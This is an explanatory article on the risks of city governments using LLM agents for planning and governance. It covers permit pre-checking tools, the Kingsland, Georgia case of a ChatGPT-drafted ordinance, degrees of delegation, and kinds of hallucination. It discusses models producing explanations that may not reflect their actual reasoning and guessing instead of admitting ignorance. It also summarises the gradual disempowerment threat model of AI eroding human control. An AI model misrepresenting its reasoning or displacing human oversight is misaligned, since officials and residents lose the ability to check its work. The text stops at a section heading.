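# Risks of delegating city planning and governance decisions to AI agents

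## City decisions and the AI agents now used in them

City governments decide matters ranging from what may be built on a street to how long a traffic light stays green. Since about 2023, their staff have begun to use large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to draft documents, summarise public comments, check permit applications and answer residents' questions. Some of these models now work as agents, which means that software connects them to files, databases and other programs so that they can carry out a series of steps towards a goal. The risks include false statements in official documents, biased recommendations, errors that spread from one office or system to another, and decisions for which no one is accountable. How serious each risk is depends heavily on which decision the software is used for and at what stage.

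### How a city decides

Suppose the owner of a corner lot in a US city wants to build a forty-apartment building. Zoning is the local law that divides a city into districts and sets the uses, heights and densities allowed in each. It permits only detached houses on this lot, so the owner asks the city to rezone it. Details vary between states, and more between countries, but the process usually goes roughly as follows.

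To rezone land, the owner files an application with the planning department, whose staff check that it contains the necessary drawings, surveys and fees. They can return an incomplete application but cannot grant or refuse the rezoning. A staff planner then asks other departments about traffic, water and fire access, compares the request with the city's comprehensive plan (its long-term policy for growth), and writes a report recommending approval, refusal, or approval with conditions. The report is only advisory, but it may be the one document that everyone who votes has read, which gives the planner considerable influence.

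The city consults residents at the same time. It notifies nearby owners and publishes the date of a hearing, residents write in, and staff collect and often summarise the comments. Residents have a right to be heard but no veto. A planning commission, typically a board of appointed residents, holds a public hearing and votes on a recommendation. The elected council usually holds its own hearing, then votes on an ordinance. That vote changes the law, though in some cities the mayor can veto it. An owner or neighbour who objects to the outcome can appeal, in most states to a court. Judges mostly consider whether the city followed its procedures and had a lawful basis for its decision, and seldom whether they would have voted the same way.

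After the rezoning, the owner still needs a building permit, and officials have much less discretion over that decision. In *2025 Honolulu City and County Permit Process* (2025), the City and County of Honolulu describes its building permits as "ministerial", a legal term for decisions in which staff apply fixed rules and must approve plans that comply. Honolulu handles 14,000 to 16,000 building permits a year.

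The council is even less directly involved in signal timing. It funds the traffic department and may set a general policy, such as priority for buses. Within that policy, an engineer, or software the engineer has configured, decides how many seconds of green each approach gets. Nobody posts a notice or holds a hearing, and the change takes effect at once. The engineer can also undo a bad timing the same afternoon, whereas by the time a council regrets a rezoning, the building may already be up.

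### What an LLM is and how an agent works

An LLM is a very large set of numbers fitted to text. During training, the model receives a passage and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Training then adjusts the numbers to make the piece that actually came next more likely. To write an answer, the software picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on city uses, describes a second phase in which developers train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, and on human ratings of its answers. The resulting program follows requests in ordinary language across many subjects, including ones it was not specifically trained for.

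An agent runs such a model in a loop, which Han and colleagues divide into perception, memory, planning, action and learning. Suppose a planner asks an agent to check the corner-lot application and draft the traffic part of the staff report.

Perception turns the application's drawings, maps and tables into a form that the model can process. Memory provides information that the file lacks. The model's short-term memory is the text in its input during the current session, and its long-term memory is kept outside the model, in databases and document stores. A common design splits the zoning code and old reports into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the model's input. PlanGPT, a research system for planning documents, uses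 a similar design. Han and colleagues warn that a search by meaning can return a passage that is on the right subject but out of date or about the wrong place.

In the planning step, the model breaks the goal into parts, such as listing the missing documents, finding the nearest traffic counts, estimating the added trips and writing the text. It acts by producing a structured request that ordinary software executes, which is known as tool use. The request might search the parcel database, run a traffic simulation, send an email or, if the agent has access, change a traffic signal. The result goes back into the model's input, and the loop continues until the agent produces a final answer or a person stops it. Learning here means anything that changes later behaviour, from a stored note about a failed step to further training of the model. Developers can also link several agents, each with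 its own role, that exchange messages in plain language.

Cities automated decisions long before they used AI agents. SCOOT and SCATS, two signal-control systems that date from around 1980 and run in cities worldwide, use data from road sensors to adjust green times. They follow logic that engineers configured in advance, so an engineer can trace a change back to a rule. Reinforcement learning replaces the rules with trial and error. A program tries many timings, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward *r* at each step, such as minus the number of waiting cars. It gradually adopts the behaviour with the highest expected total *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less. Such a program can do well at the task it was trained for, but Han and colleagues list poor transfer to new settings, opacity and weakness in unexpected events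 among its limits. An LLM agent needs neither a rule for each case nor a reward for each task, and it can explain its output in words. Han and colleagues count this as a gain in interpretability. The explanations do make the output more readable, but the model generates them in the same way as its answers, so they may not describe how it reached those answers.

### What cities use now

In *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, Makridis reported for the polling firm Gallup that 43% of US public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, up from 17% in the second quarter of 2023. In the 2025 figures, 21% of employees used it daily or several times a week, and only 37% said their organisation had a clear AI strategy. These figures cover the whole public sector, so they are a rough guide to city halls. Use is probably higher now, since Gallup's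 figure for all US workers was 52% in the second quarter of 2026 (Semafor, *More US employees are using AI, poll finds*, 2026). In a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, published by the technology-policy think tank ITIF (2026), more than 70% used AI, but just 18% thought governments were using it effectively.

Much of this use is drafting. In San Jose, California, according to O'Brien's *Liberal mayor proudly outsources part of his job to ChatGPT* (2025), the mayor's aides drafted talking points with ChatGPT and the city used it to help write a $5.6 billion budget. A transport official there set up an agent to sort correspondence about grants and pull out the due dates, then used it to help draft a 20-page proposal that won $12 million for electric-vehicle chargers. The federal government later withdrew the money. By October 2026, according to Planetizen's *When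 AI goes rogue*, the common office assistants could also send email, fill in web forms and connect to other systems, so a planning office that bought a drafting tool in 2025 may now own one that can take these actions.

Other cities offer AI assistants to residents. Sandy Springs, Georgia, launched one on its website on June 17, 2026. Green explains in *Developing the Sandy Springs AI Assistant* that the city first tested a version that copied the website every night. The city found that if weather delayed a fireworks display, this version could still have the old start time. Its developers therefore wrote software that sends each changed page to the assistant's document store as soon as an employee edits it.

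New York City publishes a register of algorithmic tools that make or help to make decisions affecting the public. For 2025, 19 agencies reported 86 tools, up from 55 the year before, according to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). Many are not LLMs, including several statistical models that rank child-welfare cases by risk and a system that estimates flood depth from road cameras. The Department of City Planning reported one tool, Voice to Vision, which it has used for two neighbourhood plans. LLMs tag residents' comments by place and theme, and another LLM drafts summaries with references to the original comments. Staff review the tags and summaries before publication. The Department of Buildings reported no tools, but it may still use some, because the city relies on agencies to declare their own tools, according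 to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

Honolulu has gone furthest in making such software part of an official procedure. Since September 1, 2026, anyone who wants to build, extend or alter a one- or two-family home there must first run the plans through CivCheck, a commercial pre-checking tool. The Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting set out the rule in *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1* (2026). Applicants upload their drawings, fix the problems CivCheck flags, and receive an ID number and watermarked plans. The department rejects applications that lack these. Commercial projects, solar panels, fences and several kinds of minor work are exempt. City staff still do the full plan review, and passing CivCheck does not guarantee a permit.

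According to the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, CivCheck uses AI to extract the contents of plans into structured data, then tests those data against fixed rules. The AI can misread a drawing, but a given set of extracted data always yields the same result. In this respect CivCheck is closer to the older signal systems than to a chatbot, and it is not an agent in the full sense.

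Seattle tested CivCheck outside its live permit process between March and October 2025, then recommended only a voluntary pilot that would check whether applications were complete. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *How the AI tech required for residential permits works* (2026) nevertheless lists Seattle, with Denver and San Jose, among the cities already using the system. Everett, Washington, is expanding its own permitting pilot, according to Seattle DJC's *Everett expands AI tech test to speed housing permits* (2026). O'Brien reported that Stockton, California, tried out an agent that might have booked parks and swimming pools for residents, but decided against buying it because of the cost.

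The more ambitious systems are still in the research literature, including LLMs that choose traffic signal phases and agents such as TrafficGPT, which retrieves and analyses traffic data on request. *Urban Planning in the Age of Agentic AI* (Liu, Zhe and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for an "agentic AI urban planner" in which one agent divides a planning task, specialised agents work on land use or transport, and another merges their results into alternative plans. No city runs this system. Northeastern University's *AI is helping design cities. How should urban planners proceed?* describes an experiment in which agents spoke for the residents of two Beijing neighbourhoods in planning meetings. The researchers measured higher participant satisfaction and inclusion.

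### The case for using them

*While Honolulu Waits For Permits, These Cities Are Already Building* (Leonard, 2026) cites national research that links permit delays to higher housing costs and rents. When Honolulu's delays were at their peak, code reviews took about a year for homes and more than two years for commercial buildings, a spokesman for the city's permitting department told Aloha State Daily for *DPP to launch new permitting software Aug. 4* (2025). Staffing was one cause. A State of Hawaii analysis of the delays put the department's vacancy rate at around 25% in June 2024 and described constant turnover that left inexperienced people reviewing plans. Poor applications were another cause, the department's innovation director said in Route Fifty's *How tech sped up Honolulu's housing permits* (2025).

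Pre-checking is meant to catch problems in poor applications early. In Seattle, the median application for a small residential building goes through 2.6 rounds of intake screening and 3.7 rounds of plan review, and each round takes about a month. If software flags a missing survey, the architect can add it the next day, and a reviewer doesn't have to write a letter asking for it.

The Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting reported results from live use in *DPP Launches Priority Review to fast-track permits using CivCheck*. It compared 19 residential permits that had gone through the tool with 17 that had not. Permits that had gone through CivCheck took an average of 32.5 days to review, compared with 73 for the others, and reviewers asked for an average of 7.7 corrections, compared with 23.5. These differences are large and in the direction expected from the mechanism, but the groups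 are small, and CivCheck was optional at the time, so careful designers may have been more likely to try it. A Civil Beat investigation that Newsday carried in June 2026 also pointed out that the official clock starts only when an application leaves CivCheck, so the review times exclude the hours applicants spend correcting plans inside the tool.

City-wide permit times are weak evidence of AI's effect. Civil Beat found that the median wait for a new building permit fell from four months to two and a half after Honolulu replaced its permit software in August 2025 with a system called HNL Build. CivCheck had only about 130 registered users by then, far too few to explain much of the fall, and the time for a round of residential code review had already fallen to under two weeks before either system launched. The median wait for commercial permits rose from 85 days to about four months. Caires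 (2026) reports in *Honolulu building permit backlog grows despite AI processing tools* that by September 2026 applications had risen by 34% since the launch of HNL Build and the backlog had grown. Pre-checking probably saves rounds of review, but nobody has yet measured conclusively how many.

Seattle measured accuracy more carefully than time. Its staff had given 90 reasons for rejecting 29 past applications. The trial version of CivCheck covered 55 of those reasons and found 48, or 87%. It also called for a land survey in four cases where staff had used their discretion to waive it, including a project on a steep site where all the work was inside an existing basement. In plan review, CivCheck and the reviewers agreed on 91.7% of 1,262 checks. In 6.4%, CivCheck passed something a reviewer sent back, and in 1.9% it flagged something the reviewer accepted. A wrong pass delays the applicant,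 but it does not lead to an unsafe building as long as staff still check everything.

The time savings in Seattle are projections. The city estimated that the trial version would have cut median intake screening from 54.5 days to 29, and that a version covering every intake check would cut it to 8, if applicants fixed every error the tool found. It expected a much smaller percentage reduction for plan review, from 161 days to between 117 and 146. About six teams review each plan in parallel, so the total review time falls only when the slowest team finishes sooner.

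The case for drafting and resident assistants rests on their low cost and on users' reports. San Jose paid about $400 per ChatGPT account, which one day of saved work would roughly cover, provided that checking the output doesn't take up the time saved. The official who won the charger grant said that such applications used to take many evenings and weekends. Sandy Springs got its assistant through a no-cost partnership with the vendor, and residents can use it when city hall is closed. In July 2025, when San Jose was still training its first thousand users, its mayor predicted that staff in finance, human resources and grant writing would become 20% to 50% more productive.

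## When help from an agent becomes a delegated decision

An agent saves an official time by doing some of the official's work, which may include judgement that the law expects the official to exercise. Delegation here means letting an agent's output settle a matter that an official or elected body was meant to settle. A city can delegate openly by giving software the power to act, or unintentionally when busy people sign whatever the software produces.

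### Five degrees of delegation

The degrees below differ in what a person still has to do before the agent's output affects anyone.

| Degree | Planning example | Traffic example | If the official does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The agent writes up a rezoning report from the planner's own conclusions | The agent writes a notice about signal timings an engineer has chosen | No decision exists |
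| Recommending | The agent reads the file and advises approving forty apartments with conditions | The agent compares three timing plans and advises using one | No decision exists |
| Deciding subject to approval | The agent marks a permit application "refuse" and a clerk confirms it | The agent sets new green times and an engineer must accept them | The decision waits |
| Acting subject to veto | The agent issues a fence permit after two days unless a planner objects | The agent changes the timings at 5 p.m. unless an engineer cancels | The decision takes effect |
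| Acting alone | The agent issues the permit at once | The agent retimes the signals every few minutes | The decision has already taken effect |

An official who gets a recommendation from an agent still has to make the decision, using the recommendation as one input. If the agent decides subject to approval, the official only has to accept or reject a finished decision. If the official has only a veto, the agent's decision takes effect unless the official objects. For example, when the engineer responsible is off sick, a traffic signal timing plan that needs approval doesn't start, but one subject only to a veto starts on schedule.

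Cities already use AI at the lower degrees of delegation, such as drafting. Clearfield, Utah, publishes council minutes that ChatGPT summarised from a transcript, with the City Recorder responsible for final approval, according to the Florida League of Cities' *City Spotlights Meetings and Minutes* (2025). A post on the council forum of the City of Lago Vista, Texas, comes closer to using AI for recommendations. The poster uploaded the city charter and two versions of a personnel policy, then asked ChatGPT for an "unbiased view" on whether the policies complied. Lexington, Kentucky, has ruled out the highest degree of delegation for some matters. Its policy forbids AI to approve transactions on its own and requires employees to review results before using them, according to lexingtonky.news' *Lexington council reviews AI policy amid privacy concerns*.

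More delegation isn't always riskier. SCOOT and SCATS, two older traffic signal systems, act on their own, but an engineer can quickly reverse a bad timing change. Drafting is the lowest degree of delegation, but a draft ordinance can end up as law.

### Signing without deciding

Formal delegation is written into a rule or contract, so anyone can look up its limits. Delegation can also happen in practice, when an official signs off on a matter that an agent's output has already settled. Because the official still decides on paper, the council and the public have little reason to look closer. Courts have their own tests for when advice counts as a decision, but a simpler test for judging how a city actually works is whether the official would have noticed and changed a wrong output. If not, the official has delegated the decision to the agent.

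A person needs time, relevant knowledge and access to the facts behind an agent's output to notice an error, and then needs authority and some willingness to delay the work in order to change it. The same person may be able to catch some kinds of error but not others. For example, a planner may see at once that a report names the wrong street but be unable to tell that its traffic estimate is 30% too low.

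How often an official overrules an agent is weak evidence of whether the official is checking its work. An engineer who accepts 99% of an agent's traffic signal timings may be careless, or the agent may be very good. A city could test this by adding some deliberately wrong timings to the engineer's queue, with a safeguard to stop them taking effect, and counting how many the engineer corrects.

A better model doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes in the final document, because reviewers may come to trust it and correct fewer of its errors. Suppose a share *e* of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers correct a share *c* of those. Then *e*(1 − *c*) of all drafts still have a serious error after review. If 5% of drafts have one and reviewers correct 80% of them, 1% still have one after review. If a better model halves the error rate to 2.5%, but reviewers trust it and correct only 10%,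 the figure rises to 2.25%, more than twice as many as before. These numbers are invented, and how well real reviewers perform would have to be measured.

The same test should apply to work done by people. A council member voting on a long ordinance seldom checks each clause against the city code, relying on staff to get it right. This usually works because whoever wrote the clause knew the code or looked it up. When a model writes the clause, someone else has to check it, and everyone can easily assume that somebody already has.

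### Kingsland, Georgia

Such delegation is usually hard to observe from outside, but one small city has an unusually full record. In 2026 the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 public records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions used to write laws. Some refused and a few sent screenshots. Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in coastal Georgia, handed over his entire ChatGPT history. It contains 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026, all on a free account, according to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). Spell has run the city since 2014 and often does work that would otherwise go to a lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer. He told Hsieh that ChatGPT let him hand off grunt work and get out to manage construction projects.

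In late 2025 Spell heard that a data center might come to Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. He found rules that DeKalb County, Georgia, was considering and gave them to ChatGPT on December 23 with the instruction "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia". He had a draft in under a minute. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the final document, including its preamble and its standards for water, noise and generator testing. Less than three months later the council passed the ordinance 3–0, with one member absent. Before the vote, one member praised the work but admitted not knowing who had put it together. Nobody had told the council about ChatGPT's part in it, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), and Kingsland had no documented policy on AI use.

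News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) reports that the ordinance, adopted on March 9, 2026, confined major data centers to light and heavy industrial districts and required most of them to be at least 500 feet from residential zones. The ordinance also required closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water. But Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026), and the ordinance let the city manager waive the cooling requirement. The city also had not held the public hearing that Georgia law requires before a zoning decision.

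Eleven days after the vote, a businessman named Kirk Tovey asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centers. Spell learned about the missing hearing in April, when he met Emily Floore of the environmental group St. Marys Riverkeeper. Later that day, while working on a follow-up email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". Spell maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary, but in the city's public notice he apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight", and the city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days.

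By then the project had run into opposition. The commander of the nearby naval submarine base asked the mayor to postpone Tovey's request, citing water, electricity and effects on the base. Tovey withdrew the request on May 4, according to *Florida businessman suspends data center plans in Camden County* (The Current GA, 2026). Spell then recommended a moratorium on data centers, according to *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (The Current GA, 2026). *Garden City temporarily halts data centers to study their impact* (Ambus, 2026) listed Kingsland among the places that had passed one by June. The council later rescinded the ordinance, according to *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026).

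The city passed other texts faster, including an ordinance on backflow, in which water runs the wrong way and can contaminate the public supply. ChatGPT offered to turn a draft into a full ordinance, add a resolution setting fees and write a guide for staff, and Spell answered "yes" to all three offers. Two weeks later the city passed the result almost unchanged, according to Raw Story. When Hsieh asked the water superintendent about the fees, the superintendent did not recognise one and said that customers should have paid another, a $25 registration fee, only once instead of every year. Spell also used a single prompt to produce a Title VI policy, which commits a city to the federal ban on racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The city passed it four days later and changed only the contact details.

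Spell told Hsieh that a person reviews every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing. That policy is fine if the review is real. Kingsland's review failed for the data center ordinance, which named a district that doesn't exist and still got past the manager and three council members over eleven weeks. Errors like this are better evidence of failed oversight than the short sessions, some of only three minutes, that the AI Governance Institute cites. The logs only record what happened in the chat window, and Spell may have read the drafts carefully elsewhere.

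The water fees fail it too, but for a different reason. The superintendent could identify the mistake when a reporter asked, so someone at the city knew enough to catch it. Either the draft didn't reach that person before the vote, or it did and they missed the error. The Title VI policy is harder to judge. Nobody has reported an error in it, such policies are mostly standard wording, and four days is long enough to read one, but we don't know whether anyone would have noticed if the draft had left out a duty.

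Kingsland's officials did decide whether to regulate data centers at all, and they later decided to rescind the ordinance. But in practice they had delegated much of the detail, which matters a great deal in zoning because it includes where a building may go and what its owner must do.

### The model's errors and the officials' errors

The nonexistent district was probably the model's mistake. DeKalb does have an M-2 (Heavy Industrial) district, which appears throughout the hearing papers for its own proposal (DeKalb County, 2026), so ChatGPT most likely kept the term in the rewrite. But Spell's prompt didn't ask it to check the result against Kingsland's zoning code, and anyone who knew the code could have caught the error quickly. The fee is a similar case, because a model can produce a plausible list of charges but has no access to what a water department intends to charge unless someone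 supplies it.

The city was responsible for scheduling the hearing and failed to do so, though a good legal assistant, human or not, might have warned Spell. Other Georgia governments have made similar mistakes, apparently without a chatbot. Jones County rescinded its data center ordinances in November 2025 because it may not have passed them legally, according to GPB's *Jones County rescinds zoning ordinances around data centers due to legal issues* (2025). The Current GA reported that a commissioner in Camden County, where Kingsland is located, complained that the county's own data center draft was "rushed-through". Spell also chose not to tell the council how he had written the ordinance, and chose to ask for a less incriminating email.

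AI probably did make it easier to rush. DeKalb's staff had worked on the original rules with the county's water department, the power company, the regional planning agency, developers and residents. In August 2025, three of the county's five community councils asked for more time and two recommended rejecting the rules. In October, one of the councils asked for another delay because it still had no final draft to review. The planning commission postponed its vote once before recommending approval in November. In June 2026, after about a year of debate, the county commission unanimously rejected the rules, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026). Kingsland had already enacted its adaptation of them by then.

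Cities have long copied each other's ordinances, often sensibly, but they risk adopting a rule without knowing the reason for it. DeKalb County's staff, for example, defended their distance requirements partly by arguing that the county depends on a single water source. An official who adapts the text by hand has to read each clause, and so has at least a chance to ask whether its reason applies locally. When an agent rewrites the text in a minute, the official loses that chance unless they deliberately make time to check.

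Kingsland isn't the only government with this problem. In September 2026, a commissioner in Fulton County, Georgia, accused colleagues of relying on AI to draft major policy and asked for rules (DiRienzo, *Should officials use AI to write laws?*, 2026). The dispute concerned agenda items that one commissioner said AI tools had drafted fully or partly (WSB-TV, *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds*, 2026).

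### Reasoning agents or assistants

Some researchers think the remedy is a more capable kind of agent. In *Reasoning Is All You Need for Urban Planning AI*, Yang, Li and Biljecki argue that planning needs systems that reason explicitly, which they contrast with statistical systems that learn patterns from past decisions. A system trained on where a city has put its parks will tend to favour the same sorts of neighbourhood, even if the old pattern was unfair. They argue that a reasoning agent could apply a principle such as equity, prove that a proposal breaks no rule, and explain itself in steps the public can inspect.

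They express the task as an optimisation problem. The agent looks for the proposal *p* with the highest total score

*w*₁*o*₁(*p*) + *w*₂*o*₂(*p*) + … + *w*ₙ*o*ₙ(*p*)

among those that satisfy every hard constraint, such as a height limit. Each *o* scores the proposal on one objective, for instance equity or sustainability, and each *w* is the weight that stakeholders give to that objective. The agent must also produce a chain of reasoning that is valid, complete and traceable to the planning data, rules and stakeholder input.

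The most convincing part is the checking of hard constraints, which Yang and colleagues would give to a symbolic solver, software that tests logical conditions exactly. The solver could have compared the districts in Kingsland's draft with those in the city code and flagged the one that didn't match. But it can only test rules that somebody has encoded, and the paper lists ambiguous and conflicting regulations as an open problem.

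Delegating the choice of weights, which set how much each goal counts, is a bigger problem. Suppose plan A scores 0.9 for housing and 0.3 for sunlight, while plan B scores 0.5 and 0.8. With weights of 0.6 for housing and 0.4 for sunlight, A wins by 0.66 to 0.62. With equal weights, B wins by 0.65 to 0.60. An official who approves the winning plan without choosing the weights, or at least seeing how changing them would affect the result, has delegated the political part of the decision.

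The explanation may not help much with this. The formula requires the chain of reasoning to be valid, but it doesn't require it to be how the model actually arrived at the proposal. Yang and colleagues concede that LLMs can generate plausible but invalid reasoning. In their design, a person at the end can accept a proposal or ask for a revision. That is close to letting the model decide subject to approval, so it still depends on whether the person would notice a bad proposal.

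*Urban planning in the era of large language models*, by Zheng, Xu and colleagues, proposes that models assist human planners. A planner describes what a site needs, an LLM suggests ideas, and the two go back and forth. A second model turns the result into layouts. LLM agents then simulate residents to predict how people would use the place. Planners refine the output and correct its biases, particularly biases towards places overrepresented in the training data.

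Zheng and colleagues tested a model called Qwen2 on questions from professional planning exams. They report that its largest version outperformed the top 10% of human planners on questions about planning concepts. This is a good reason to consult such a model, but it also means that planners will find it harder to correct the model's answers on those concepts. The result doesn't extend to local facts, such as whether Kingsland has a heavy industrial district, because general planning exams don't test them.

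Both proposals leave the final decision with people, so they are more alike than their titles suggest. They differ mainly in whether they expect errors to surface in formal checks or in conversation with a planner. Kingsland needed both. ChatGPT was only ever Spell's assistant, but giving an AI that role on paper doesn't guarantee either safeguard.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

A planner might reasonably accept each of these small delegations and still worry about their combined effect. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that handing over control to AI in many small steps could leave people without real influence over the systems they live in, even if no AI tries to seize power. The paper is about civilisation as a whole, but Transformer presents Kingsland as a real-world example of how the process might work.

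Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument with the premise that large systems such as governments and economies broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. Zoning has often served existing homeowners at the expense of people who would like to move in, and a critic could raise this as an objection. But the argument depends only on governments having some connection to human wishes that AI could weaken, not on governments being fair.

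The second step is that this connection has two sources. People steer systems explicitly, for instance by voting, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought to run. In a city, an ordinance normally passes through a planner, a lawyer and a clerk, any of whom may object or recognise that a clause makes no sense. This seems right to me for well-staffed cities. But Kingsland lacked much of that staff and Spell was already doing the work himself, so ChatGPT may have displaced fewer people's judgement than the argument implies.

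The third step is that both kinds of influence weaken as systems rely less on people. But AI can also strengthen explicit control. According to the Florida League of Cities, Reno, Nevada, offers live AI translation of council meetings through a service that supports more than 60 languages, which lets more residents follow them. The Kingsland case partly supports both views. Staff did not catch the errors before the vote, but public pressure worked afterwards. However, that pressure was over a 700-acre development that people could see coming, and a mistaken $25 fee is unlikely to get the same attention from people such as a riverkeeper or a naval commander.

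The fourth step is that where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. If a council judges its city manager by how quickly problems disappear, the manager has a reason to want fast ordinances and reassuring emails, and can produce both with little effort using ChatGPT. But residents and journalists can use the same tools to check an ordinance, and a council can change what it rewards. The step is plausible where the people who benefit from a bad incentive also control the software, and less plausible elsewhere.

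The fifth step is the claim that trouble in one system spreads to others, for example when companies use economic power to shape regulation. Connections between institutions can also limit the damage. In Kingsland, a state hearing requirement, an environmental group, a military base and a records request put outside pressure on city hall. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these checks work only while people run them, and that AI could weaken them all at once.

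The sixth step is the conclusion that if enough systems drift together, people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently and perhaps to the point of extinction. No city case can establish a claim that large. It requires the drift to continue across many institutions without people reversing it, whereas Kingsland's council reversed its ordinance within months.

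Kulveit and colleagues think reversal will get harder because institutions that keep people involved will lose out to competitors that don't. This is more convincing for companies than for cities, since a city rarely shuts down because its permits are slow. Still, Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Transformer that smaller governments feel pressure to keep up with their peers, and that she sees employees use AI output without reading it or adapting it to local conditions.

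*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. The objection matters for the extreme conclusion, but much less for city government, where a free ChatGPT account was enough to produce most of an ordinance. The local version is weaker in its claim that the change is gradual. To show that judgement in Kingsland has eroded, someone would have to compare its recent ordinances with those from before November 2023, and count how many borrowed clauses officials changed when they still had to retype them.

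## False statements in plans, reports and advice

Many false statements are harder to spot than the nonexistent zoning district in Kingsland's ordinance, which was easy to check. The usual term, hallucination, means a false statement that a model presents as fact, but it covers mistakes with quite different causes. A planning office would do better to ask what a reviewer would have to look up to find each mistake.

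### Five kinds of error

Take the corner lot again, where the owner wants to build forty apartments, and suppose that an agent drafts the staff report. The draft could go wrong in at least five ways:

- An invented fact or source: the draft cites a 2022 traffic study of the street, but nobody ever did one. The football match that never took place, which an AI tool supplied to police in Birmingham, England, was an error of this kind.
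- An outdated rule: the draft asks for two parking spaces per apartment, which was the requirement until the council changed it last spring.
- A rule from the wrong place: the draft applies a neighbouring city's height limit, because both cities have a district called R-3.
- A wrong calculation: the draft works out how many apartments the code allows from the area of the whole lot, when the code says to subtract the strip reserved for widening the road.
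- An omission: the draft doesn't mention that part of the lot floods.

A reviewer can find out in a few minutes that a traffic study cited in a report doesn't exist. An outdated parking rule is harder to catch, because a web search may turn up old copies of the code that seem to confirm it. A calculation that uses the wrong area looks fine until someone redoes it with the right one. If the report leaves out flooding at a site, the reviewer has no sentence to check. This omission isn't strictly a hallucination, since every sentence in the report can be true, but a council that never hears about the flooding may approve homes there.

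### Why models make these errors

An LLM generates likely text, and a made-up citation can be as likely as a real one. Staff reports often cite traffic studies, whose titles usually contain a street name and a year. A model can therefore produce a convincing title for a study that doesn't exist.

AI agents can misstate a city's rules partly because so many other cities have similar ones. Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026), in *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, collected the codes of 9,239 US cities and counties. Such codes share much of their vocabulary but differ in their numbers, so when someone asks about side yards in one small city, wording from hundreds of other cities fits almost as well. Peskoff and colleagues also found that the standard collections of legal text for AI research mostly lack local ordinances, because cities publish them through commercial websites built for reading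 in a browser. AI companies may have gathered more ordinances for training, but they seldom disclose their training data.

Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, use the term "regulatory hallucination" for cases where a model blends elements from different places or periods into a requirement that doesn't exist. A model may rely on outdated rules because its training text ends at some date, and a rule that stood for thirty years will probably appear in that text far more often than its replacement.

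Part of the reason models guess instead of saying they don't know may be how developers score answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing always scores better. With a 9-point penalty, which might be about right for a rule that someone will build to, guessing scores better only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right. A model tuned with no penalty will guess too often for a permit office.

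Current models can run code to do arithmetic, so their wrong calculations probably come more from choosing the wrong inputs than from adding badly. Models omit facts partly because a report that leaves out flooding, for example, reads just as smoothly as one that includes it. Newer models aren't always better at avoiding omissions. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on questions about software code because it more often left out key facts.

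### What retrieval fixes

The usual remedy is retrieval, which means searching the city's own documents before the model answers. Giving the model the current zoning code leaves far fewer gaps for it to fill with invented rules or rules from another city. Retrieval also helps with outdated rules if someone keeps the document store current. Sandy Springs had to rebuild its assistant's update process for this reason.

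Retrieval does much less to prevent omissions. Codes contain many exceptions that sit chapters away from the rules they modify. A search for apartment parking may return "one space per apartment" and miss a later clause that waives parking near rail stations, because that clause never uses the word "apartment". State law may also override the city's rule, so an answer can quote the city code perfectly and still be wrong. Peskoff and colleagues point out that a legal AI system has to work out which layer of law governs a question, as well as find the text. Retrieval also doesn't stop a model from putting the wrong lot area into the right formula.

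LLMs may answer questions about local rules less accurately when the prompt doesn't name the place. In *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave twelve LLMs, two of them in two modes, 400 multiple-choice questions about Hong Kong's fire safety code. They asked each question once with Hong Kong named in the prompt and once without. Accuracy was lower without the name in twelve of the fourteen runs, the same in one and higher in one. Most of the drops were only a few percentage points, which could be chance for any single model, but the direction was fairly consistent.

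Grok-4, which could search the web as it answered, scored highest of any model when the prompt named Hong Kong (90%) but also dropped the most when it didn't (to 83.75%). One model is weak evidence, but this is consistent with search helping mainly when it targets the right jurisdiction. A planner who works in one city all day can easily forget to name it in the prompt.

### How often models get things wrong

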